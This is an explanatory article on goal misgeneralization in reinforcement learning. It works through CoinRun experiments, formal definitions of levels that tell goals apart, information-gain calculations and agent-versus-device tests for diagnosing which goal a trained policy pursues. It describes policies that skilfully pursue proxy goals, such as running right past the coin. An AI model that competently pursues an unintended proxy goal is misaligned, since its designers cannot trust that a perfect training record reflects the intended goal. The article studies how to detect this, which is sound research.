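# Which test inputs can tell apart rival hypotheses about a trained policy's goal

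## Why does success in training leave a policy's goal open?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The best-known cases come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The failure can occur even when the score is right and the system earned nearly the maximum throughout training. Several goals may lead to the same behaviour in every training situation, so a perfect record fits all of them equally well. To find out which goal a system has learned, researchers need to test it in a situation where the candidate goals lead to different behaviour. Much of the research therefore concerns how to find such situations and how far a result from one of them carries over to others.

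### One game, three goals

The standard example is a video game called CoinRun, which Cobbe and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin lies at the far right. The obstacles in between, some of which move, kill the character on contact. A level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1000 time steps.

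A *level* is one fully specified instance of the game, with every platform, crate and enemy in place. A computer generates levels from numbers, so the supply is practically endless. The *training distribution* is the collection of levels from which training draws, together with how often each kind comes up. The *reward* is the score. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of the game in which the coin is worth 10 points and everything else is worth 0. The *policy* is the rule that training produces, which takes in what is on the screen and returns a move or a set of probabilities over moves. Training adjusts this rule to raise its average total reward, without anyone writing a goal into it.

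Suppose the finished policy reaches the coin in 95 levels out of 100 and dies in the other five, for an average reward of 9.5. It may have learned to get the coin, but other goals would produce the same score because the coin always lies at the right-hand end, next to a wall. A policy that heads for the end wall and dodges equally well hits the coin on its way and also averages 9.5. So does a policy that moves right whenever it safely can. "Get the coin", "reach the end wall" and "move right" are three *goal hypotheses*, claims about what the policy pursues that are precise enough to predict its behaviour on untried inputs. Getting the coin is the *intended goal*, the one the designers had in mind. Reaching the wall and moving right are *proxy goals*, which lead to nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not in every other situation.

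Extra training levels help settle a policy's goal only if they separate the candidate goals. In the CoinRun of *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the generator varies the number and type of platform sections, the location of crates, and the location and type of obstacles, but the coin always stays at the far right. More such levels give the policy practice at jumping chasms and dodging saws, but they don't train it to prefer the coin to the wall. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that a level gives no training signal against a proxy goal if every optimal way of pursuing the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a CoinRun replication that set aside the first $10^8 - 1$ generated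 levels for training. The agent still ran to the end of the level and typically ignored a coin that lay halfway.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call the underlying condition goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals $U$ and $\tilde U$ if, for every distribution in the set $\mathcal S$ that training uses, the policies that maximise $U$ are exactly the policies that maximise $\tilde U$. Suppose also that somewhere outside $\mathcal S$ every policy that maximises $\tilde U$ scores very badly on $U$. Then, by their lemma, a training method that may return any agent that is optimal on $\mathcal S$ may return one that pursues $\tilde U$ on new distributions. Doing everything right in training therefore does not prove that a policy has the right goal, though the lemma does not establish how often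 such a policy has the wrong one.

According to Shah and colleagues, which of the candidate goals a policy learns depends partly on chance, such as the random numbers a network starts with, and partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its learning method to favour some solutions over others. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour a proxy when it relies on simpler features than the intended goal or can be achieved more often along the way. "Move right" seems to meet the first condition, since it doesn't require recognising coins, so it is a sensible but unconfirmed guess about what a policy will do. Behaviour outside training can be consistent even when training leaves the goal open. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), maze agents chose between pairs of objects that had never appeared together in training.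 The training objective did not constrain these choices, but most of them still fitted a stable ranking.

### When behaviour fits a goal

Shah and colleagues use behaviour to make the word "goal" more precise. A policy's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* to perform task X in setting Y if one can view what it does in Y as solving X, meaning that it performs X well there without further tuning. They took the idea from the intentional stance, philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal that one may ascribe aims to a system when doing so makes sense of its behaviour.

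A policy's consistency with a goal is defined relative to a setting. The same CoinRun policy can be consistent with "get the coin" on levels where the coin lies at the end and inconsistent with it on levels where the coin lies in the middle. Shah and colleagues therefore speak of training goals and test goals, and deny that a policy's behaviour reveals a unique objective across all settings.

A policy can also have several goals in one setting. On the training levels, reaching the coin, reaching the wall and moving right are all training goals. Under the definition, the training levels alone can't determine which of them is the real goal.

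The definition does not require the network to contain a representation of the coin or anything like a desire for it. A gigantic lookup table from screens to moves would qualify if its moves reliably brought the character to the coin. This makes the definition easy to apply from outside, but it also allows many goals, some of them contrived. Shah and colleagues therefore required their own examples to involve a non-trivial task on which the system scores close to the best possible.

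One might suspect that the trouble comes from neural networks being hard to read. A toy example of theirs suggests otherwise, because in it the learned goal is just three numbers. An assistant learns to book flights for a user called Alice. It gives each flight the score

$$\theta_{\text{cost}} \cdot \text{cost} + \theta_{\text{stops}} \cdot \text{stops} + \theta_{\text{night}} \cdot \text{night},$$

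where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise, and it books the flight with the highest score. Alice likes cheap flights, dislikes night flights and strongly dislikes stops, so her true weights are $(-1, -5, -3)$. In one training case she takes a non-stop night flight that costs 7, over a night flight with one stop that costs 4 and a day flight with one stop that costs 8. Her weights score the three at $-10$, $-12$ and $-13$, and the non-stop flight wins. Now try the weights $(1, -5, 2)$, which belong to somebody who enjoys paying more and flying at night. The scores are 9, 1 and 3, and the non-stop flight wins again. The only other training case comes out the same way. Alice's dislike of stops settles both choices, so neither of them shows which way she leans on price or on night flights. An assistant with the second set of weights has a perfect training record, and on the test list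 it books the worst flight available by Alice's own lights. Anyone could open it up and read the weights. The training choices still could not have told it which weights were hers.

### A wrong goal or a lost skill

A policy that misses a coin in a new level may have a different goal, or it may have stopped working. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that shows both kinds of failure. It moves through a three-dimensional world full of obstacles and must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each episode. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. During training, a partner bot that knows the order is present part of the time, and the agent learns to follow the bot.

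When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This is a *capability failure*, because the policy no longer acts competently towards any goal on the new input. With the view upright, they replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed it across the whole obstacle course and kept losing reward, even though it could observe its recent rewards. This behaviour fits the goal "follow the partner" rather than "visit the spheres in the right order", so it is goal misgeneralization.

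An agent that does nothing, or acts at random, usually ends this game with a reward of 0 or 1, whereas an agent that follows the anti-expert ends far below zero. The two failures also differ as evidence about the agent's goal. "Follow the partner" and "find the right order" both predict that the agent will travel from sphere to sphere, so an agent stuck in one spot supports neither hypothesis. A test of goals is therefore informative only if the policy keeps its skills when the environment changes.

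Shah and colleagues include this in their definition, which also requires that the policy be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They provisionally count a policy as capable if a little tuning would bring out the behaviour much faster than learning it from scratch. If the coin is on a ledge higher than the character can jump, we can't tell from a policy running past it whether the policy was pursuing the coin.

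Langosco and colleagues do not impose that condition, but they offer a way to measure whether behaviour is goal-directed at all. Take the path $\tau$ that a policy follows. Compute how probable the path is if some agent pursuing some goal produced it, averaging over the possible goals $R$ with prior weights $\eta(R)$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R).$$

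Langosco and colleagues then compute the same kind of average over "devices", policies that do not optimise for anything. If the path is more probable for an agent than for a device, and reward is low, they call it goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, this method gave a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a policy that walked reliably to where its target used to be, the same as for a policy that solved the task properly. It gave about 0.07 to a policy that had memorised one route and wandered once its starting point moved. They concede that the calculation becomes unmanageable in larger worlds, and in CoinRun they used a cruder test, counting a capability failure when the character died or got stuck. Sometimes watching the agent is enough to tell the two kinds of failure apart. In the videos that accompany *Goal Misgeneralization*, the CoinRun agent skilfully dodges monsters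 and obstacles on its way to the wrong place.

### Inputs changed on purpose

The flipped view and the anti-expert are both *counterfactual inputs*, which someone has deliberately changed to see what the policy would do if one feature were different. The practice is older than the term goal misgeneralization. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) rebuilt the Atari game Amidar, in which a player fills in line segments on a board while avoiding enemies. Their version let them add or remove objects and adjust their properties, so they could change the game itself rather than alter pixels to fool a network. In one test they filled in a single segment before play began. The board was, if anything, closer to completion, yet the agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude. Even a tiny change can therefore make a policy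 incompetent, and an input that does this can't be used to test the policy's goal.

Counterfactual inputs can lie at very different distances from training. A *nearby perturbation* is a small change to a familiar input. In the coin game, one would take a level that the policy already solves and slide the coin a few steps back from the end wall. (Small does not mean possible in training. No sequence of moves could have produced Witty and colleagues' altered board.)

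A *held-out variation* is an input kept out of training that recombines or extends familiar features. An example is a new level, longer than any in training, with the coin halfway along on top of a crate. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between recombining and extending with simulated physics. Training varies friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or varies gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 recombines values that appeared separately in training. A test with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 goes outside the training ranges, and Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a policy from standard methods to generalise correctly there.

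A *novel option* is a kind of action that was never available in training. An example would be a lever near the start of the level that gives the reward of 10 without the coin. This would separate "get the coin" from a fourth hypothesis, "get whatever gives the reward". Moving the coin can't separate them as long as the coin is the only source of reward. The lever test would be informative only for a policy that could find out what the lever does, and a simple CoinRun policy probably couldn't.

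Researchers disagree about which of these ranges a claim about a policy's goal has to cover. Shah and colleagues define the goal separately for each setting, and a goal that fits the policy's behavior under small changes need not fit it under larger ones. Friedl and colleagues cover the wider range by defining an agent as a map that assigns a policy to every shift their model of the environment allows, including all the shifts that training never used.

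## What makes an input able to tell two goals apart?

An input can distinguish two goals if they call for different behaviour on it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues defined this precisely for training, where they wanted an adversary to pick levels that discourage a policy from pursuing a proxy goal. Their definitions also help with diagnosing which goal a finished policy pursues, but diagnosis needs a stricter condition and has to allow for accidents.

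### Distinguishing and non-distinguishing levels

Let $R$ be the true goal and $\tilde R$ the proxy, each written as a rule for handing out reward. For a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$, the *expected return* $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the total reward the policy earns on average under $R$, with later rewards counting for less. A policy is *optimal* for a goal on a level if no other policy has a higher expected return there. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

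$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

A level is *C-distinguishing*, for a constant $C \ge 0$, if at least one proxy-optimal policy gets a return under the true goal that is more than $C$ below the best possible. With $C = 0$, every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing. With a larger $C$, some levels are neither, because proxy-optimal policies can lose some of that return there, but never more than $C$.

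In one environment built by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. In most training levels the cheese is in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy goal, which can be written as a reward of 1 for first reaching the corner. As an invented example, suppose the cheese is 10 steps to the mouse's right, the corner is 10 steps to its left, and each step after the first shrinks a reward by 1 per cent. A mouse that goes straight to the cheese gets a cheese reward of $0.99^9$, or about 0.91. A mouse that walks to the corner and stays there gets none, and one that walks to the corner and then back to the cheese gets $0.99^{29}$, or about 0.75. Both mice that visit the corner are optimal for the proxy, because it gives no reward after the first arrival.

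This level is C-distinguishing for any $C$ below 0.91, because one proxy-optimal policy loses that much, but the mouse that comes back for the cheese loses only 0.17. Some ways of pursuing the proxy lose a lot on such levels, but a particular policy may use none of them. This is why Abdel Sadek and colleagues call these levels "possibly" distinguishing in the full name of their definition.

The definitions are also asymmetric, because they depend on how much true reward a policy loses by pursuing the proxy, but not on how much proxy reward it loses by pursuing the true goal. That suits training, since designers don't mind if a policy neglects the proxy, but it can mislead someone who wants to diagnose a policy. For example, if walls block off the corner but the cheese is within reach, no policy can earn any proxy reward, so every policy is optimal for the proxy, including those that avoid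 the cheese. The level therefore counts as distinguishing, even though a mouse that walks straight to the cheese is optimal for both goals.

If walls block the cheese but the mouse can reach the corner, every policy earns zero under the true goal, so the level is non-distinguishing and useless for training. It can still help with diagnosis, because a mouse that competently goes somewhere other than the corner isn't pursuing the corner.

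For diagnosis, the behaviours that the two goals call for should not overlap at all:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \,\cap\, \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta) = \varnothing.$$

The maze with the cheese on the right and the corner on the left meets this condition, since a cheese-seeker and a corner-seeker set off in opposite directions. The observer also has to record where the mouse goes first. An observer who records only whether the mouse got the cheese cannot tell a cheese-seeker from a mouse that went to the corner first and then to the cheese.

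### Three goals, three levels

Whether a level distinguishes two goals depends on which two are being compared. The table gives the predictions of the three CoinRun hypotheses for a standard level and two altered ones, assuming the policy plays without mistakes.

| Level | "Get the coin" | "Reach the end wall" | "Move right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with the coin at the end wall | Runs to the end and takes the coin | Runs to the end and takes the coin | Runs to the end and takes the coin |
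| Coin on a ledge halfway along | Climbs to the coin | Runs past the coin to the end wall | Runs past the coin to the end wall |
| End wall open, coin out of the way | No definite prediction if there is no coin in the level | Stops at the wall, or comes back to it | Walks through the wall and carries on |

In the third level the coin can't stay in its usual place, because touching it ends the episode before the policy can walk through the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested CoinRun policies with both kinds of change.

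None of these three levels separates all three goals. Moving the coin separates "get the coin" from the other two, and opening the wall separates "reach the end wall" from "move right". A single level could combine both changes, with the coin on a ledge and the end wall open. A policy that seeks the coin would climb to it, one that seeks the end wall would stop at the wall, and one that moves right would walk through the opening.

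### What one episode is worth

Real policies make mistakes, and they sometimes hit a coin by accident. A hypothesis about a policy's goal therefore predicts a probability for each outcome. Dividing an outcome's probability under one hypothesis by its probability under the other gives the *likelihood ratio*, and multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

In an invented example, a policy either seeks the coin or is indifferent to it, and the two hypotheses start out equally probable. The coin lies halfway along the level, on ground that many routes cross. A coin-seeker picks it up in 95 per cent of episodes and dies in the rest. An indifferent policy runs into it in 50 per cent of episodes, which is the *baseline rate*. A pickup is then $0.95/0.50 = 1.9$ times as probable for a seeker, so it raises the probability of seeking from 50 to about 66 per cent. A miss is $0.50/0.05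 = 10$ times as probable for an indifferent policy, so it lowers the probability of seeking from 50 to about 9 per cent. On this level, it therefore takes more episodes to diagnose a policy that keeps taking the coin than one that keeps missing it.

Moving the coin to the end of a detour, where an indifferent policy hits it only 5 per cent of the time, changes both ratios to 19 to 1. A single pickup on this level is stronger evidence than four in a row on the other level, since $1.9^4$ is only about 13.

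| Level | Coin-seeker's pickup rate | Baseline rate | Pickup favours seeking by | Miss favours indifference by | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95% | 95% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 0 bits |
| Coin on a common route | 95% | 50% | 1.9 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 0.21 bits |
| Coin up a detour | 95% | 5% | 19 to 1 | 19 to 1 | 0.71 bits |

The last column is the *expected information gain*, the amount by which one can expect an episode to reduce uncertainty about the goal. Even odds between two hypotheses amount to one bit of uncertainty, so no level could yield more than that here. For a level $x$, goal hypotheses $h$ and outcomes $y$,

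$$\text{EIG}(x) = \sum_h p(h) \sum_y p(y \mid h, x)\, \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid h, x)}{p(y \mid x)},$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the outcome averaged over the hypotheses. For the coin on a common route, a pickup has an average probability of 0.725 and a miss of 0.275, which gives

$$\tfrac12\left[0.95 \log_2 \tfrac{0.95}{0.725} + 0.05 \log_2 \tfrac{0.05}{0.275} + 0.5 \log_2 \tfrac{0.5}{0.725} + 0.5 \log_2 \tfrac{0.5}{0.275}\right] \approx 0.21.$$

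On the standard level, each outcome has the same probability under both hypotheses, so the logarithm of the ratio of those probabilities is always zero, and a million perfect episodes there would leave the odds at 1 to 1.

The formula comes from statistics. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* traces the idea of choosing experiments by their expected information to Dennis Lindley in 1956. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) reviews its later use and notes that the expected information equals the mutual information between the outcome and whatever one wants to learn. *Optimal Bayesian design for model discrimination via classification* (2018) describes mutual information as the most popular criterion for designing experiments to choose between rival models.

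The calculation is still useful when the hypotheses seem to predict plainly different things, because the input may tell them apart poorly. *Practical optimal experiment design with probabilistic programs* (2016) gives an example from an experiment by the psychologists Medin and Schaffer on how people sort objects into two categories. Medin and Schaffer favoured designs in which one model would put an object in category A and its rival would put it in category B. In the design they used, the models disagreed in this way about only one object, and only slightly, and the other objects contributed little. Its expected information gain was 0.03 nats per participant (a nat is about 1.44 bits), against 0.08 for the best of 933 possible designs. Similarly, a coin on a common route is a weak test because "get the coin" and "ignore the coin" lead to the same result half the time.

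Expected information depends on prior beliefs as well as on the level. A researcher who already thinks indifference is 90 per cent likely can expect only about 0.30 bits from the detour level, although the likelihood ratios are still 19 to 1. Some measures don't use a prior. *Model Selection in Systems Biology Depends on Experimental Design* ranks experiments by the Hellinger distance between two models' predictions, which runs from 0 when the predictions are identical to 1 when no outcome is possible under both. For the three levels in the table, the distance is 0, 0.39 and 0.75, which ranks them in the same order as expected information does.

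With more than two goals, it usually helps to choose each level based on the last result. Suppose that "coin", "wall" and "right" are equally probable and that the policy plays without mistakes. The total uncertainty is $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. The level with the moved coin yields 0.92 bits on average. Two times in three, the policy will run past the coin, which leaves one bit of uncertainty between "wall" and "right". The level with the open wall then resolves that bit. The expected total is $0.92 + \tfrac23 \times 1 = 1.58$ bits, the same as from the single level that combines both changes. Rainforth and colleagues give the general rule that the expected gains at successive steps add up to the expected gain from the whole series.

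### Where the rates come from

The calculation is easy once we know how often each kind of policy would pick up the coin. The baseline rate takes less work to estimate. Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible and counted how often the policy would have run into it anyway. To estimate the rate for a coin-seeking policy, one could train a second policy on levels with randomly placed coins and run it on the test level. Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues (2024) show in *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* that researchers can search for informative experiments if they can simulate each rival model, even if nobody can write down the model's probabilities. They studied human decision-making, and they also mention cases in cognitive science where researchers ran many experiments before noticing that their experimental conditions could not tell the rival models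 apart.

"Indifferent to the coin" is also a slightly different hypothesis from "seeks the end wall". Touching the coin ends the episode, so a perfect wall-seeker would jump over a coin in its path and pick up coins less often than a policy that doesn't notice them. A policy trained only on levels with the coin at the end has had no occasion to learn to avoid coins, so the rate at which a policy would pick them up by accident is probably the better comparison. The choice of comparison matters because a pickup is stronger evidence against the hypothesis that the policy avoids coins than against the hypothesis that it ignores them.

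Rainforth and colleagues warn that the method is only as good as the match between the assumed model and the real process. If the policy has a fourth goal that nobody listed, the formula will still give a sizeable number of bits of information about the listed goals.

### Why the policy must keep its skill

All the rates above assume that the policy plays as well on the changed level as it did in training. If a new obstacle on the detour level kills the policy 80 per cent of the time before it gets near the coin, whatever its goal, the pickup rates fall to 19 per cent for a seeker and 1 per cent for an indifferent policy. A miss is then only $0.99/0.81$, or about 1.2, times as probable for an indifferent policy as for a seeker. A researcher who overlooked the deaths would still count each miss as 19-to-1 evidence, and after two misses would put the odds against coin-seeking at 361 to 1 instead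 of about 1.5 to 1.

Recording deaths as a separate outcome prevents this mistake but can't recover the lost evidence. Four in five episodes still carry no information about the goal, so the expected yield drops from 0.71 bits to 0.14.

An experiment can also be very informative about the wrong thing. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) splits the expected information from an outcome $Y$ into information about which model $M$ is right and information about that model's parameters $\Theta$:

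$$I(Y; M, \Theta) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; \Theta \mid M).$$

In the coin game, $M$ would be the goal and $\Theta$ might be how well the policy jumps. A standard level with an unusually wide chasm could reveal a lot about jumping and nothing about the goal. Choosing levels by the total would quite likely favor that level, so a test of goals should use only the first term.

### Agents and devices

Deaths are easy to count. It is harder to judge a policy that survives but ends up somewhere odd, since it may be pursuing an unexpected goal or merely wandering. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, introduced the comparison of agents with devices that Langosco and colleagues later took up. With equal prior probability for both, the probability that an observed path $\tau$ came from an agent is

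$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

where $p_{\text{agt}}$ and $p_{\text{dev}}$ are the path's average probabilities over goals and over devices.

Calculating $p_{\text{agt}}$ in a grid world starts with finding the best moves towards every possible goal from every square. The agent takes a best move with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other move with probability $\varepsilon$, and the calculation averages over all values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1. If every step of a 20-step path is the only best move towards one particular square, the average over $\varepsilon$ is $1/21$. With 400 equally probable goals, the path has a probability of at least $1/21 \times 1/400$, or 1 in 8,400. A system that moved at random in four directions would produce that path about once in a trillion attempts.

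A device in these experiments is a table that gives the next move for each combination of the last move and the kind of cell in front. Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a small grid with four coloured balloons, which were the only possible goals. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation classed it as a device. The calculation classed it as an agent when it went straight to a balloon, and even when it took 66 steps over a trip that needed 36. After 100 random moves, the triangle's probability of being an agent was 0.08.

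Langosco and colleagues adapted the method to check their definition of goal misgeneralization. They used a 20 by 20 grid, let any accessible square be a goal, and wrote rules that produced four types of path. The misgeneralizing path takes the shortest route from a random start to the target's old place. In the capability-failure path, the agent makes up to 50 random moves from an unfamiliar start, and if it crosses a memorised route, it follows that route to the end. The other two types reach the real target, either in its old place or in a new one.

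The misgeneralizing path scored 0.9999 and the capability failure scored 0.0674, so the score separates purposeful movement from wandering. It does not separate the misgeneralizing policy from the successful ones, which also scored 0.9999. Distinguishing those requires a second step, which is to compute $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$ times the prior for each goal $R$ and compare the results.

The 0.0674 comes from the negative logarithm of the wandering path's probability, which was 72 under the agent description and 69 under the device description. Blind guessing among four moves for 50 steps would give $50 \ln 4$, or about 69, so neither description predicted the path better than guessing. The device description won only because it did slightly less badly. A low probability of being an agent is a sign that the behaviour doesn't fit the listed goals, and doesn't show that a mechanism has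 been found.

This test was also easy for the method, because the agent description favours near-shortest paths to a square and the rules produced exactly such paths. A trained network would probably move less directly. The roundabout trip of 66 steps suggests that the method can tolerate some indirect movement, but it was a single hand-made example.

The verdict also depends on which goals the calculation allows. One of the triangle's paths followed the walls, and an observer might say that the triangle wanted to avoid them. With only balloons as possible goals, the calculation firmly classified it as a device. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for a different one. The calculation favored "agent" only when it allowed goals to change midway, and favored "device" otherwise. "Move right" in CoinRun could have the same problem, since "go right, and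 jump if something is in the way" is a short rule about how to react. A policy that followed this rule with great skill might count as a device, and so would not be a case of goal misgeneralization by Langosco and colleagues' formal definition.

### Why the full calculation does not scale

The agent description requires solving the environment for every goal on the list. In a small grid, a computer can do this exactly. In CoinRun, where the policy sees only pixels, the obvious substitute is to train a separate policy for each candidate goal and measure how often it produces the observed path. Langosco and colleagues report about 30 GPU hours for each of their training runs, so 400 goals would take about 12,000 hours for training alone. They add that it is hard to define a useful prior over goals, and that a system of several interacting agents doesn't fit neatly into either category.

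Expected information takes a lot of computation to estimate for a related reason. If the outcome is a whole path, there are far too many possible outcomes to list, and Rainforth and colleagues explain that estimating the probability of each path then requires simulations inside simulations. A CoinRun tester can instead reduce each episode to "took the coin", "reached the end" or "died or got stuck", which leaves few enough outcomes to do the arithmetic by hand. However, two goals that lead to the same outcome on that list will then look identical, however different the routes the policy took.

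## What did moving the coin and opening the wall show in CoinRun?

Nobody can run the full calculation in CoinRun, so researchers changed the levels and counted the outcomes. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) first reported what a trained policy does when the coin is moved. A fuller account by Langosco and colleagues, published a year later, also covers an invisible coin, a test of the network's reward estimates, and levels whose end wall lets the character through.

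### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained each policy for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the end wall. The network received one screen at a time and had no memory of earlier ones. After this training, a policy's goal could still have been to get the coin, reach the end wall or move right.

They then put the coin at a random spot that the character could reach. The policies generally ran past it and carried on competently to the end of the level. This happened in all ten training runs, each with a different random seed. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a forum post about the same project, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) add that a published model from another team also ignored the coin unless it bumped into it. So "get the coin" doesn't describe what these policies do, but "reach the end wall" and "move right" both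 still fit. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later saw a similar pattern in their mazes, where policies that failed at the true goal kept enough skill to pursue the proxy.

The CoinRun policies still picked up some coins. Langosco and colleagues' runs with an invisible coin show how often this happens by accident. A policy that ignores coins should skip visible and invisible ones equally often. But the policies skipped visible coins somewhat less often than invisible ones, and Langosco and colleagues do not explain why.

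The coin may have attracted the policies slightly, but there are other possible explanations. A run counts as a skip only if the policy misses the coin and reaches the end, so the count also falls if a coin in an odd place confuses the policy and it dies or gets stuck. Seeing the coin might also change when the policy jumps, and so how often it hits the coin by accident. Shah and colleagues ran a replication with a different training algorithm, averaged over ten seeds, and their standard policies earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. Only picking up the coin earns reward, so these policies must have taken it about equally often in both conditions, which counts against a strong attraction. Counting pickups, skips and deaths separately, with the coin visible and then invisible, would help to explain the gap in the original policies.

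A later result shows why the choice of baseline matters. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) ran a standard policy on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels with randomly placed coins, and it took the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. That rate alone is weak evidence that the policy pursues coins, because a crude program that switched at random between three rightward moves, one of them a jump, took the coin in 55.50 per cent. If the crude program also played 50,000 levels, the gap of 3.63 points is far too large to be chance, since its standard error would be about 0.3 points. But Armstrong and colleagues find it plausible that the trained policy did better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

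They may well be right, but their baseline can't confirm it. The crude program is less skilful than the trained policy, so a difference in coins collected could come from skill or from coin-seeking. The invisible coin test avoids this problem because the same policy plays with the coin visible and invisible. Where a crude program gets more than half the coins, a pickup is weak evidence of coin-seeking in any case.

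Individual episodes were more informative. In one, the standard policy reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, even though the coin was in plain view behind the agent. A competent coin-seeker would have turned round. In another, monsters were near the coin. Taking the coin ends the level, so a coin-seeker could have grabbed it before the monsters arrived, but a policy heading right still had to get past them. The standard policy stayed stuck on the left. This episode is weaker evidence than the first, because getting stuck may also be a capability failure. Armstrong and colleagues were promoting their own proprietary method, which gave them a reason to show the standard policy doing badly, but their results agree with the earlier experiments.

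### A few misplaced coins in training

Koch and colleagues also trained new policies with the coin placed randomly in 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of levels. Even 2 per cent, or roughly 2,000 levels in 100,000, made coin-skipping much rarer. A reader of the forum post, adamShimi, estimated from the chart that the rate of coin-skipping fell to about a third.

The same reader noticed that deaths and stuck episodes became more common. A policy that dies halfway can't skip the coin and reach the end, so some of the improvement may have come from these failures rather than a change of goal. Shah and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring reward, which a policy can't raise by dying. They trained policies with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level, and the policies then collected coins throughout the level. That result also counts against the hypothesis "run to the last fifth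 of the level, then get the coin", which would have fitted the new training levels perfectly.

The success of these policies shows that such networks can learn to recognise and chase coins, so it is unlikely that the task was too hard for the original policies to learn. It doesn't show what the original policies were pursuing, because they were trained differently. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses the contrast between the two kinds of policy to illustrate a formal test of intention. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have behaved differently had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. The original policy runs to the end even when the coin is guaranteed, so by this test it did not intend to get the coin. The policy with varied training did intend to get it, because it stops heading for the end once the coin is directly in front of it.

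adamShimi asked whether the misplaced coins came first, last or at random during training, and more recent work suggests that their timing could matter as well as their number. In Brown and Young's maze experiments, agents trained to seek one object and then another still valued features of the first. When the two objects shared a feature, swapping the order of the stages could change the agent's final preferences considerably. A CoinRun policy that met its misplaced coins only at the end of training might therefore keep more of its habit of running right, though the CoinRun experiments did not test this.

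### The actor, the critic and the open wall

Moving the coin could not distinguish "reach the end wall" from "move right". To try to tell these goals apart, Langosco and colleagues examined two parts of the network separately. They had used an actor-critic method, in which one shared image-processing network feeds two outputs. The *actor* gives probabilities for the next move, and the *critic* gives a single estimate of the reward still to come.

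Training compares the reward the character gets with the critic's estimate. Suppose the critic estimates 6 for some screen, and the character then gets the coin, worth 10. The moves did better than expected, so training makes the actor more likely to repeat them. If the character had died, training would have made them less likely. After training, the actor chooses moves without using the critic's estimate, so it can choose moves that lead to screens with low estimates.

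Langosco and colleagues investigated what raised the critic's estimate by collecting 950 images from the beginning, middle and end of levels and from beyond the end, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped which parts of the screen most affected the estimate. The end wall showed at least as strong an effect as the coin, though they accept that the coin might still have had some influence.

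Next they made the end wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the character reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin usually lies in training, so an actor whose behaviour matched the critic's estimates would have stopped there or come back after passing through.

The policy never stopped at the end wall in 114 episodes, so its true rate of stopping is probably below 3 per cent. That is strong evidence against the goal "reach the end wall and stay there". A policy whose goal was only to touch the wall once would already have succeeded, so its later moves can't count against that goal, but it would have no particular reason to keep going right every time. A more serious worry is that training episodes ended at the coin, so the policy never had to stop at the wall or find its way back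 from beyond it. A policy seeking the wall might overshoot for lack of practice, although it would be surprising if it never returned. The replications by Shah and colleagues and by Armstrong and colleagues did not include a permeable wall, so this conclusion still rests on the original 114 episodes.

Langosco and colleagues describe the actor and the critic as having different proxy goals, "move right" and "move to the wall". But if the policy is the rule that turns screens into moves, its goal is whatever the actor pursues. The critic forecasts reward, and on the training levels it correctly forecast a high reward near the end wall because the coin was always there. When the coin is missing, that forecast is wrong, but forecasting a high reward near a wall is different from trying to reach it.

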